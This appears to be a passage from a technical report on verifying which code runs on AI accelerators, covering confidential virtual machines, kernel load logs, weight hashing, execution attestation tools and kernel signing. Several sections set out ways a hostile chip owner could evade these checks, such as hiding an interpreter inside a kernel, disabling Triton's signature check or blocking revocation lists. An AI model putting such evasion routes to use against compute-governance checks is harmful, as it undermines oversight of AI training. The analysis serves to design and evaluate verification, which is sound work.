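New hardware could enforce the most important rule, that compute units run code only from approved pages. Checking a permission on each page would add much less overhead than hashing instructions as the GPU fetches them, and CPUs have long used a similar permission to stop programs from executing data. It would probably be best for firmware to check each kernel at load and mark its pages as approved, and for hardware to refuse to run code from any other page. NVIDIA could then fix mistakes in the checking code with an update, and the hardware rule would be simple enough to test thoroughly before manufacture.

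Such a chip would take years to design and deploy. For GPUs already in data centres, an attested virtual machine that controls loading and launching is the option researchers can build without NVIDIA's help, because the operating-system driver is open source. NVIDIA would have to write and sign a firmware check.

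## Recording which code was loaded

Host software supplies every kernel that the GPU runs, so a record of kernels can begin with the host. A verifier that knows exactly which software is in the host's confidential virtual machine can work out which kernels that software can send. The hardware for this is already on sale. Logs of individual GPU binaries, hashes of a model's weights and traces of execution would give more detail, but engineers would have to build more of the system themselves.

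### Measuring the host's virtual machine

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are the main technologies for confidential virtual machines on servers. Both produce a signed report of what a virtual machine contained when it started, but the default report can leave out the application. On an AMD server set up according to NVIDIA's deployment guide, the report covers the virtual machine's firmware, its operating-system kernel and start-up arguments, and the initial RAM disk, a small file system. It does not cover the main disk, which usually holds the application.

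Suppose the research institute from the earlier example keeps both its weather simulation and its training program on the main disk. The report would be the same whichever program ran, even if the institute replaced both with something else.

A measured, read-only disk closes most of this gap. Linux has a feature for it called dm-verity:

1. When the institute builds the disk image, a tool hashes every block of the disk. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash.
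2. The institute puts the root hash in the start-up arguments, which the processor's report covers.
3. While the machine runs, the operating-system kernel checks each block against the tree of hashes as it reads the block, and refuses any block that doesn't match.

The report now depends on every byte of the disk. The start-up code must also not attach any other disk, because the institute could keep an unmeasured program there. A small application can run from the initial RAM disk instead of the main disk.

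Read-only disks are inconvenient for a cloud service that receives its programs in containers, which package an application with the libraries it needs. The measured image can include the software that starts containers, but not containers that arrive after boot. Intel TDX solves this problem by giving each virtual machine four run-time measurement registers, which software can extend but not rewrite. The container software hashes each container image and adds the hash to a register before starting the container. SEV-SNP has no such registers, but a virtual security chip running at a higher privilege level inside the virtual machine can provide them.

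However, nothing forces software to extend a register. The verifier therefore has to read the measured image and confirm that it hashes every container, gives the operator no way to log in and start other programs, and does not fetch scripts from the network. If the image contained a Python interpreter that runs any script it receives, the verifier would learn almost nothing about the GPU's work from the measurement.

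The verifier also needs the GPU's own report, which covers firmware and settings. Intel's Trust Authority service handles this report together with the processor's (Intel, 2026). Software in the virtual machine collects both, Intel checks the processor's report and passes the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and the customer gets back one signed result. The combined result does not prove that the GPU is attached to that virtual machine, because Intel's design also allows the GPU to be on a remote server. The verifier has to trust that the measured software collected the report from the GPU it uses.

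This method works well with just-in-time (JIT) compilation. If the image contains the compiler and the model program, the verifier has everything that determines the new kernels except the input data. But the verifier, or someone it trusts, must be able to inspect the image. Changing one line of a training script also changes the measurement.

### The cost of confidential mode and the number of GPUs it covers

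Measuring the virtual machine gives little information about the GPU unless the GPU also runs in confidential mode. Otherwise the host's owner could send kernels to the GPU from outside the virtual machine.

Confidential computing now works across multiple GPUs. NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper, Protected PCIe, is generally available, and Intel's service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the technology is in its third generation with the Rubin architecture. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, encrypts every bus and supports attestation of the whole rack.

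Public measurements came later. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found earlier measurements of single Hopper GPUs but only one earlier paper on several. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same machine and disks. The inference figures below are lost throughput, and the training figures are increases in the time per step.

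| Workload | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with unmodified serving software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference with patched software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| Inference, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model, mostly 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
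| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic ran at almost its normal speed. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU came from communication with the host. Submitting a kernel took 15.7 microseconds (µs) instead of 3.45 µs, and the extra time rose to about 31 µs in an eight-GPU set-up. CUDA graphs reduce this delay by starting many kernels with one submission. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

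The 34–39% loss had a related cause. The serving software normally copies each new token to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode the copy blocked the software, so the GPU sat idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of the loss.

Software cannot eliminate the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of these links by 10% to 18%, which slows training more than most inference because the GPUs exchange results at every step. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 98% of normal performance, which fits the well-tuned inference results but not the training results.

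A frontier training run could lose much more than 13%. It spans many servers, which normally move data directly between GPU memory and the network card. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this direct route, so data has to pass through the host processors at both ends. They did not measure how much this slows training. They also left out the time for attestation and start-up, but these would add little to a run that lasts weeks.

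### Logging each GPU binary

A measured virtual machine narrows down which kernels could run, and a load log records which ones the program loaded. The log is also easier to share, because a developer might refuse to show an inspector its whole disk image but agree to hand over a list of hashes.

Software in the measured virtual machine could keep the log as follows:

1. The loader receives the final machine code, after any JIT compilation, and puts it in memory that the user's program cannot change.
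2. It computes the SHA-384 hash of the code.
3. It writes an entry with a serial number, the hash, the length of the code and the identity of the GPU.
4. It adds the hash to a run-time measurement register and then sends the code to the GPU.
5. When a verifier asks, the processor signs the register's value together with a fresh random number.

The log can be stored on an ordinary disk because the verifier can detect changes by checking it against the signed register value. Suppose the program loads vector addition, with hash *m*₁, and then matrix multiplication, with hash *m*₂. If the register starts at zero, it ends at H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂). If the owner deletes the first log entry, the verifier computes H(0 ‖ *m*₂), which does not match the signed value.

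SEV-SNP offers another way to sign the log. A virtual machine can put up to 64 bytes of its own data in the attestation report. At start-up, it can create a key pair and place a hash of the public key in those bytes. It can then sign each log entry with the private key, and the report ties those signatures to the measured software.

The log would be small. Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on a language-model training program with 73 kernels, whose hashes would take up about 3.5 kilobytes. Hashing a one-megabyte GPU binary should take a processor core a few milliseconds at most, and the loader has to do it only once.

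The closest published system is *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to detect attacks on robots and other embedded devices. For every launch, it records a counter, a hash of the kernel, the numbers of blocks and threads, and the place in the host program that requested the launch. Recording the place exposes an attack that a log of loaded code would not reveal. An attacker might replace a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate kernel that nearly always finds no obstacle. Both hashes are on the list of known kernels, but only the detector's is allowed at that place in the program.

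WarpGuard's hash is too weak to use against a hostile owner. The prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit function for which an attacker can find two inputs with the same output. The hash also covers only the position and operation code of each instruction, so changing a constant or swapping two registers could alter a kernel's result without altering its hash. Lindenmeier and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the hash covers all instruction bytes, but their description of the implementation does not support this. Computing a SHA-384 hash over the complete machine code would fix both problems.

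A load log can also miss code that the GPU runs from an ordinary data buffer. NVIDIA GPU memory has no permission bit to prevent this, and WarpGuard does not address it, so the logging software would need to control launches and jumps, as Honeycomb does.

### Generated code and interpreted instructions

JIT compilation creates a different problem. If the loader hashes code after compilation, the log contains the hash of every generated kernel, but the hash of a kernel made for an unusual data shape won't be on any list of known hashes. A long research run could contain hundreds of such entries, and a forbidden kernel would be hard to pick out among them.

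The developer could keep a copy of each generated binary for later inspection. Alternatively, the log could record the source code and the compiler's version and settings, so that the verifier can repeat the compilation and compare hashes. This works only if the compiler always produces identical output from identical input. Some tools try several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so the log would also have to record which version they kept.

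A more serious problem arises when a kernel interprets instructions that arrive as data. For example, a kernel could read a list of numbers from memory and multiply two matrices when it reads a 1, add them when it reads a 2, rescale the result when it reads a 3 and stop when it reads a 0. Each number comes with the addresses of the matrices. The program loads and launches this kernel once. Depending on the list, the kernel can run a weather simulation, answer a user's question or train a model, but the log contains the same single hash in all three cases.

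Programmers have legitimate reasons to write such kernels, because a single long-running kernel avoids the delay between launches. If the verifier knows that a kernel is an interpreter, hashing its instruction list along with its code would help. But a dishonest developer could hide an interpreter inside a kernel that appears to do something else, and the verifier would not know which data to hash. To rule this out, someone has to analyse the kernel. Even when the developer is honest, the verifier has to interpret the list of kernels to learn anything about the model.

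### Hashing the model's weights

The weights are the most important data for many rules about AI. The same kernels can run a harmless model or a dangerous one of the same size and design, because the two differ only in their weights. To confirm that a server runs an approved model, a verifier therefore needs a hash of its weights.

Model files can exceed 100 gigabytes (GB), and an ordinary hash function processes a file from beginning to end. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing models on the GPU. The framework, from Intel Labs, divides a model into chunks, hashes many chunks in parallel with SHA-256 or SHA-384, and combines the results in a Merkle tree, which dm-verity also uses for disks.

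The tree also reduces the hashing needed after some updates. With 1,024 chunks, a change to one chunk requires rehashing that chunk and then combining pairs of hashes ten times to reach the root. This helps when a developer adjusts a few layers. But ordinary training changes nearly every weight at every step, so the whole tree has to be recomputed, and its root identifies only one saved version of the model.

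Spoczynski and Melara say their method cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the gain may be smaller. They also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The weights must reach the GPU with either method, and moving 100 GB takes about ten seconds at the roughly 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode.

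Hashing the model on the GPU can be safer as well as faster. As with kernels, the safest copy to hash is the one that will be used, already in GPU memory. The framework's sample PyTorch code instead reads the model file once to compute the hash and again to load the model, so someone could replace the file between the two reads. It also marks the model as verified before comparing the hash with any expected value.

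The hash also lacks hardware attestation, which Spoczynski and Melara list as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's extension of its confidential virtual machines to attached devices. Until that is available, the verifier has to trust the software that requests and reports the hash. A measured virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode could already give the verifier some reason to trust that software.

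### Attesting execution

A program can load the right kernel and still run the wrong instructions. Like other programs, kernels can contain buffer overflows, which let an attacker write past the end of an array. On NVIDIA GPUs, an overflow can overwrite a return address, the location where execution continues after a function finishes. This can redirect the kernel to other instructions, and a hash taken when the kernel was loaded would not change.

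Researchers have tried to detect such interference by timing how long a GPU takes to check itself, comparing its activity with earlier runs, and tracing its path through the code. All three methods aim to establish that a known program ran as written, so they would not flag an unauthorized training program that runs correctly.

#### SAGE: timing a self-check

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the oldest of the three, predates hardware attestation on NVIDIA GPUs. It was designed to establish trust in an A100 without relying on a secret key inside the chip. Its verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory on the host processor.

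The enclave sends the GPU a checking program and a random challenge. The program occupies the whole GPU while it computes a checksum of its own code, reading the code in an order that depends on the challenge. A tampered program could produce the right checksum, but it would need extra instructions and would finish late. If the checksum is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU establish a secret key. The checking program then hashes the user's kernel and calls it directly after the enclave confirms the hash.

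The timing has to be very precise. In the main test, 100,000 rounds of the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds. Adding one instruction that does nothing raised the shortest time to 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold.

That test left out one of SAGE's defences. The checker has to modify its own instructions as it runs, to stop an attacker from running an altered copy of it elsewhere in memory. With this defence on, the checker reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves idle time that an attacker could use. A variant that restored full speed took 497 seconds to verify on an AMD processor and 2,337 seconds on an Intel one, which Ivanov and colleagues considered impractical.

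The SAGE paper reports tests on matrix multiplications of two sizes. The kernels ran at their normal speed after the check, but the check took about 760 million clock cycles, compared with 215 million for the larger multiplication and about 50,000 for the smaller one. SAGE has to repeat the check before each separate kernel launch, so it would be far too slow for a training program that launches hundreds of kernels per step.

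SAGE also depends on the GPU driver being trustworthy and on the verifier knowing the GPU's exact model and clock speed. A hostile owner could replace the driver, or secretly install a faster GPU to gain time. Hardware attestation is now a better starting point, though SAGE does not rely on a manufacturer's key that an owner could extract from the chip.

#### ShadowScope: comparing activity with earlier runs

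*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recognises GPU kernels by their activity, using performance counters that count events such as instructions executed and memory reads. It first records a kernel's counts during trusted runs. It then checks that later runs produce a similar pattern, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. Short marker kernels run before and after each real one and perform a rare type of memory operation, so the verifier can find where the real kernel begins and ends.

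The tests used 18 programs, including sorting, matrix multiplication and four image-recognition networks, on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. Each attack was tried on some of them:

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Flipping bits by repeated memory access (Rowhammer) | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down memory | 100% | 4% |

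Short kernels were hardest to check, because some finished before the counters had produced 20 readings. On one sorting program, a quarter of the normal runs set off an alarm. Even at the lowest average rate, 2%, an inspector would get 20 false alarms for every 1,000 honest runs.

ShadowScope's software version would probably not work in confidential mode. It reads the counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, and Asad and Grunseid found that CUPTI disables tracing in that mode to prevent leaks.

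Almusaddar and colleagues propose ShadowScope+, a design that moves the comparison into the chip. Their often-quoted overhead of 4.6% applies to this version, which exists only in simulation. On a simulated GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010, it slowed six programs by 0.4% to 9.2%. They mention that the software version also slows programs down but give no overall figure.

#### WarpGuard: tracing the path through the code

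WarpGuard provides the most detailed evidence, because it records each kernel launch and the path the kernel takes through its own code. Before the program runs, a tool divides the kernel into basic blocks (stretches of instructions with one entry and one exit) and maps which blocks may follow which. While the kernel runs, added code reports each block as a thread enters it. The verifier raises an alarm if the kernel moves between two blocks that the map does not connect.

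Recording every thread separately would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together. In WarpGuard, one thread therefore reports for the whole warp. If the threads take different branches, one thread reports for each branch.

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, built a prototype for the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They used it to catch a real buffer-overflow attack, which made a function return into another function that should never have run. The map included both functions but not the jump between them. The prototype also records the host program's path but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the launch records with the rules.

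Tracing every block was very slow. On SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs for accelerators, run times rose by a factor of 2.4 to 128, with a mean of 39.3. Eight neural networks running on TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software, slowed by factors of 15.5 to 120. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code. One SPECaccel program that normally finished in 0.56 seconds needed 63.7 seconds just to prepare its kernels when traced.

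WarpGuard can also record only the start of each function. This cut the slowdown of the SPECaccel program "md" from 9.3 times to 1.3 times. That program has three long-running kernels, and block-level tracing had produced 2.52 billion records of 16 bytes each, or about 40 GB. The mean slowdown across SPECaccel fell only to 26.7 times, and the eight neural networks still ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Function-level tracing also misses control-flow deviations within a function.

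These slowdowns may be tolerable for a robot with spare computing power, but few companies would accept even a 1.9-fold slowdown on a large training run. WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system, the driver and its own recording software can be trusted. The recorder runs inside the process it observes and keeps its records in GPU memory that a hijacked kernel could overwrite. To work against a hostile owner, WarpGuard would need to run in a measured virtual machine and keep its records in protected memory. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could hash the trace in hardware or write it directly to protected host memory, which would also avoid much of the delay.

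## Requiring a signature before a kernel can load

A signature check can stop a forbidden kernel from loading, whereas a log only shows an inspector that the kernel has already run. The loader hashes the kernel, looks for a valid signature on that hash from an approved signing authority, and refuses to load the kernel if it finds none. NVIDIA's chips already do this for firmware. The same cryptography would work for kernels, but they are harder to sign because there are far more of them than firmware images, many different people write them, and some are generated only while a program is running.

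### From build to revocation

Suppose the research institute wants its server to run only kernels that its own security team has approved. For vector addition, the procedure would go like this:

1. A developer builds the GPU binary for the H100 on a machine that the team controls, and records the compiler's version and settings.
2. The team tests whatever the signature is supposed to vouch for. It might run the kernel on sample lists and check the sums, or only confirm that a member of staff wrote it.
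3. A tool computes the SHA-384 hash of the finished binary.
4. The team signs the hash with its private key, together with the kernel's name, its version number and the GPU generation it is for.
5. The team distributes the binary and the signature to the server. Neither needs protection on the way, because a change to either would make the later check fail.
6. The loader copies the binary into memory that the user's program cannot change, hashes that copy, and verifies the signature with the team's public key. If the signature is valid, it sends the same copy to the GPU.
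7. If the team later finds a fault, it revokes the kernel by adding the hash to a signed list of refused kernels, which every loader consults.

The meaning of the signature depends almost entirely on the testing in step 2, because the cryptography is the same whether the team spent a month testing the kernel or approved it without reading it.

Revocation is the hardest step to enforce against the machine's owner. A signature without an expiry date stays valid, so an owner can keep using a revoked kernel by blocking the updated revocation list. If signatures expire, a server that receives no updates gradually loses the ability to load its kernels. But this also affects an honest laboratory whose network fails, and it requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back. With either method, a kernel already in GPU memory keeps working until the program next loads it.

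### Signed kernels in Triton

Red Hat has built most of this procedure for Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels. Triton caches each compiled kernel in a directory on disk, and later runs load the stored binary instead of recompiling.

Triton's cache has no protection against tampering. According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), each cache entry is named with a SHA-256 hash of the compilation inputs, such as the source code, compiler version and GPU type, rather than a hash of the compiled binary. Someone who can write to the cache directory can therefore replace the binary and keep the name, and Triton will load the replacement.

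Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) adds a signature check and demonstrates it with vector addition on an AMD GPU. The developer empties the cache and runs the program at small scale so that Triton compiles the kernel. After quality checks, a tool copies the kernel's files to a second directory and signs each one with an RSA private key. The developer then gives Triton the location of the second directory and the matching public key. In the demonstration, Red Hat deleted the original cache entry and ran the program again, and Triton used the signed copy without recompiling.

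Red Hat then overwrote one of the signed files with 4,096 random bytes, and the program stopped with the error "Invalid signature". Red Hat calls this file the binary, but it has the filename of the assembly listing, a human-readable intermediate file, and the machine code is in a different file. Since the tool signs every file, a damaged binary should cause the same error.

The check has several gaps:

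- It cannot sign kernels during JIT compilation. Each cache entry includes a file that lists the full paths of the others, so moving the entry changes that file and invalidates its signature. A different file format would solve this, but there is a more basic obstacle. To sign new kernels immediately, the machine that compiles them would need the private key, and whoever controlled that machine could then sign anything.
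- It can fall back to JIT compilation. The demonstration left this option on, so if Triton does not find a kernel in the signed directory, it compiles an unsigned one and runs it. With the option off, the program stops whenever it needs a kernel that nobody prepared.
- PyTorch and vLLM, a program for serving language models, take the kernels that Triton compiles and load them with their own code. The check can act once, when the framework first calls Triton. After that, the framework uses its own cache without checking signatures.
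- The add-on verifies the files and passes their names to Triton, which opens them afterwards. Someone could replace a file in between.

An environment variable turns the check on, so the user can also switch it off. Other settings probably disable it too. According to Red Hat's account of the cache, Triton reads two other variables before it looks in the cache. One makes it use a substitute kernel that the user supplies, and the other makes it recompile every time.

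Red Hat says the check is meant to prevent accidental corruption and some denial-of-service attacks. It does not present the check as a defence against the machine's owner or offer the code as a supported product. The demonstration is still useful evidence that the ordinary signing workflow suits kernels. To restrict the owner, the check would have to run at a lower level, in an attested virtual machine or in the GPU.

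A second tool signs a whole cache at once. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) describes Model Cache Vault, which packs all the compiled kernels for a model into a container image. The developer signs the image's hash with Cosign, an open-source signing tool. Cosign creates a temporary key, has the developer log in through GitHub, Google or Microsoft, obtains a certificate for that identity, and enters the signature in a public log from which nobody can remove it. An inspector could use the log to see whether a laboratory had signed images that it never declared. However, the signature protects the kernels only until the server unpacks the image into ordinary files.

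Companies may adopt precompiled kernels even if no rule requires it. On a machine with two AMD GPUs, Model Cache Vault cut the start-up time of Llama-3.1-8B from 112 seconds to 62, because the server no longer had to compile the kernels. But Red Hat kept JIT compilation as a fallback. A system that accepts only precompiled kernels fails if no image fits the hardware, whereas one that can fall back on JIT compilation only starts more slowly.

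### Why a list of hashes grows

An allowlist can contain the hashes of approved kernels or the public keys of approved signers. A list of hashes is simpler and leaves less to trust, but it grows quickly because one piece of source code produces many binaries.

A developer might compile one matrix multiplication kernel for four number formats, because models store their weights with different precision. Each format comes in three tile sizes (a tile is the piece of the matrix that one block of threads handles at a time), and each of those versions is compiled for the laboratory's two generations of GPU. The result is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 binaries, each with its own hash.

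Every further choice multiplies the total. Triton also compiles separate binaries for different numbers of warps (groups of threads), so two warp settings would double the total to 48. A new compiler version can change all 48 binaries, and the old hashes must stay on the list as long as anyone uses the old binaries. After twelve compiler releases, the list could contain 576 hashes for one kernel, or 57,600 for a laboratory with 100 such kernels.

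A computer can easily handle a list of this size. At 48 bytes per hash, it would take up about 2.8 megabytes, and if the hashes are sorted, the loader can find any one of them in 16 comparisons. Reviewing the binaries by hand would be much harder, since at ten minutes each it would take one person 9,600 hours, or nearly five working years.

JIT compilation can make the number of binaries far larger. If the compiler builds the exact text length into a kernel, and that length can be anything from 1 to 4,096, the original 24 binaries become 98,304. Nobody would compile all of these in advance, and most would never run.

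With an allowlist of signers, the loader needs only one public key, however many kernels there are. The signer then has to approve the kernels, but can save work by reviewing the source code once and having a build machine sign all 24 binaries. This relies on the compiler to translate the source faithfully. Revoking kernels still requires a list of hashes, but only for binaries found to be faulty.

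### Operator, vendor or regulator

The machine operator, the chip vendor or a government regulator could plausibly hold the signing key. The choice affects which of the four claims about code a signature can support. The table assumes that the loader or the chip refuses unsigned code, and that the owner cannot change the public key that verifies signatures.

| Who signs | Code is unaltered | Code is known | Code has a certain property | No other code ran |
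|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | To the operator; to outsiders only if it publishes what it signed | Only on the operator's word | Only to the operator, which can sign anything |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the code or identifies its author | Only properties it tests for | Yes, for code it did not approve |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the code | Only properties it tests for | Yes, for code it did not approve |

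An operator that signs its own code gets protection against intruders and careless staff, and it can approve a new kernel in minutes without showing its code to anyone. But an outside inspector learns little from the signature, because an operator that wants to train a banned model will sign the kernels for it. The signature is still evidence that the operator approved the code, which might matter in a later dispute.

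A vendor's signature would give an inspector more assurance, provided the vendor is independent of the operator. NVIDIA already signs firmware and has the necessary equipment. Signing kernels would be far more work, though, because every customer writes or generates its own, and some customers regard theirs as trade secrets. The vendor could instead issue certificates to developers and let them sign their own kernels. This would scale well, but each signature would only identify the author and wouldn't show what the code does.

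A regulator could define the property that matters to it and test for that. But training and inference share kernels, so it cannot approve a kernel for one use and forbid the other. It would have to either sign a complete program together with its kernels, or approve nearly every kernel and rely on other evidence about their use.

Operators may also resist a regulator's key for political reasons. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency design with a back door that gave officials access to private data. A signing key gives its holder no such access, but developers would still have to hand over their code for approval, and the regulator could refuse it for reasons unrelated to safety. CNAS favours mechanisms that reveal no sensitive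 code or data, which would be hard to reconcile with reviewing every kernel.

### Phones, computers and servers that run only approved code

CNAS also cites the iPhone as evidence that hardware can keep unauthorised programs off a device. Apple has enforced code signing on a very large scale, and its products handle JIT compilation in several ways.

On an iPhone, all executable code, including other companies' apps, must be signed with a certificate from Apple, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Developers need more than a certificate to distribute an app. Outside the European Union, apps must come from the App Store, where Apple approves them after automated and human review, according to its *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.

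A JIT compiler breaks the rule because it writes new machine code into memory and runs it without a signature. Apple lets an iPhone app have memory that is both writable and executable only if the app has a special permission, which Apple reserves for its own software. The app can ask for such memory only once, and the system places it at a random address. Safari uses this permission to compile JavaScript. Daring Fireball's *Apple Disables WebKit’s JIT in Lockdown Mode* (2024) describes how Apple later gave authorised makers of other browsers access to JIT compilation to comply with EU law.

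Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who expect targeted attacks, removes the exception. Daring Fireball reports that this reduces JavaScript performance by about two-thirds. That figure roughly indicates how much JIT compilation speeds up JavaScript in browsers, but the loss for GPU programs could be quite different. Unsigned JavaScript still runs in Lockdown Mode because the browser's interpreter, which Apple has signed, carries out whatever instructions a web page contains. A signed GPU kernel that interprets instructions from a data buffer would likewise allow unsigned code to run.

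The Mac is more permissive. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a developer who distributes an app outside the App Store signs it with a certificate from Apple and submits it to Apple for a check called notarisation. Apps with Apple's stricter run-time protection may not execute unsigned memory unless the developer enables a permission for JIT compilers. The Mac checks the operating system's own programs against an allowlist. According to Apple's *Trust caches*, this is a sorted list of the programs' hashes, and the Mac looks up a program's hash when it runs. The owner can turn this check off by lowering the computer's security setting, a choice that a governance scheme could not give an accelerator's owner.

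Apple applies its strictest rules to servers. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Apple chips that answer AI requests too demanding for a phone. Each server runs only code on an allowlist that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. A separate security processor loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. Apple also forbids JIT compilation and leaves out remote login and debugging tools. These restrictions are probably practical because the servers do one narrow job with Apple's own models, so Apple can compile everything beforehand. A research cluster whose users try new kernels every day could not work this way.

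The ban on JIT compilation prevents the main processor from executing newly written memory, but it does not by itself control what a GPU may run. The main processor treats a GPU kernel as data, so a program could write one to an ordinary buffer and send it to the GPU. A complete allowlist would need a separate rule for GPU code.

Apple also publishes the measurements of all the code in a log that it cannot alter unnoticed, along with the software itself for inspection. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match the log can read it. Outside researchers can therefore examine the software that handles the requests, even though only Apple signs it. This partly answers the objection that an operator can sign anything, because an operator that signs harmful code must also reveal it.

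In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending the system to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that Apple's devices will trust only software Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish all the binaries. It does not explain how Apple approves GPU kernels or whether the servers may use JIT compilation.

In Google's data centres, the customers' devices enforce the restriction. An NVIDIA GPU would still accept an unapproved kernel, but the phones would not send their data to a server with unapproved software. This protects Apple's users well, since the server has nothing to process without their requests. It would not stop a company from training a forbidden model, because the company already has the data. To prevent that, the chip or software that the company cannot replace has to refuse unapproved kernels.

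### Analysing the binary instead of trusting a signer

A signer has to approve a kernel before it runs, but JIT compilation leaves no time for this. Software could instead analyse each new binary when it loads, as Honeycomb (Mai et al.) does for memory safety.

Because Honeycomb's validator checks machine code, it does not depend on the compiler being correct or trustworthy. Besides confining the kernel's memory accesses, it must verify that the kernel never reads a register before writing to it and that every branch leads to a known point in the kernel's own code.

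The proof about memory is mostly arithmetic. In vector addition, each thread writes its sum to the address

*c* + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number),

because each number in the list takes up four bytes. The validator recovers this formula from the machine code. The launch uses 3,907 blocks of 256 threads, so the block number is at most 3,906 and the thread number at most 255. The largest index is 256 × 3,906 + 255 = 1,000,191, and the write at that index ends 4,000,768 bytes after the start of *c*. The kernel is therefore safe if at least that much of the permitted region lies beyond *c*. This becomes one of the conditions for the launch-time check, when Honeycomb knows the actual value of *c*.

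This is slightly stricter than necessary. The "if" in the source code stops the last 192 threads from writing, but the validator does not determine which path each thread will take, so it requires 768 bytes that the kernel never uses. Mai and colleagues accepted such waste to keep the validator small, at about 12,300 lines of code. A theorem prover would allow more precise checks but add hundreds of thousands of lines.

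Developers have to change some kernels before the validator will accept them. If a kernel reads *a*[*b*[*i*]], the address depends on a value in memory that the validator cannot predict, so the developer has to add a check to the kernel. Developers must also rewrite jumps to computed addresses as a series of branches with fixed targets. The validator occasionally rejects harmless code. In one program, the compiler had turned −1 − *x* into a single instruction that the validator did not recognise as arithmetic, so the researchers had to rewrite the expression.

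Neural networks needed few changes because most of their kernels access memory in a regular pattern. Two programs that ran trained models, ResNet18 for images and BERT for text, needed no added checks. The program that trained a small language model needed 44 checks for 7,202 memory instructions. It also needed 1,529 conditions on the kernels' arguments. Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate conditions of this kind.

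Honeycomb was tested on 23 programs, all on one model of graphics card, the AMD RX6900XT. No kernel took longer than about 30 milliseconds to validate. Running times ranged from 11% shorter than normal to 27% longer. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. An image-processing program slowed down the most, mostly because the same driver copies large images slowly. The added memory checks slowed one scientific program by 19%, almost entirely because of a single check inside a loop, and moving the check out of the loop removed the delay.

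These results make the method fast enough for JIT compilation, where 30 milliseconds per new kernel would hardly matter in a long run. Applying it to data-centre GPUs would take more work because NVIDIA does not publish its machine-code encoding, so outsiders would have to reconstruct it or get NVIDIA's help. The prototype was also incomplete, because the researchers had not managed to turn on the processor's memory protection for the virtual machine containing the GPU driver.

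Of the four claims, Honeycomb supports the one about properties, using a proof instead of a signer's assurance. Its monitor launches only kernels that have passed validation, so it also excludes code without the proven property. But that property is memory safety, so a kernel for training a banned model would pass as easily as one for weather simulation. A kernel that interprets instructions from a buffer would also pass once its developer had added the required checks.

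Validation would therefore work better alongside signatures than in place of them. A loader could accept common library kernels by signature and validate anything a JIT compiler produces. Validated kernels could not overwrite approved code or tamper with the log, so the loader could record their hashes, keep copies for an inspector to examine later, and let them run.

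## Using the vendor's compiler as the point of control

A chip vendor could also enforce rules about accelerator code earlier, in the compiler that produces the binary. On most accelerators, nearly all code passes through the vendor's own compiler, so the vendor could apply a rule to that code by changing one program, without requiring developers to submit kernels for approval.

The compiler also works on PTX, a more readable form of the code than the chip receives. PTX records the type of each value and preserves the structure of loops and branches. Translation to machine code discards much of this information, according to *CuLifter* (2026), which describes a tool for recovering it from GPU binaries.

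A compiler is ordinary software, and it usually runs on a computer that the user controls. Unless the chip rejects code from other sources, a rule in the vendor's compiler restricts only the people who choose to use that compiler.

### The compilers for NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

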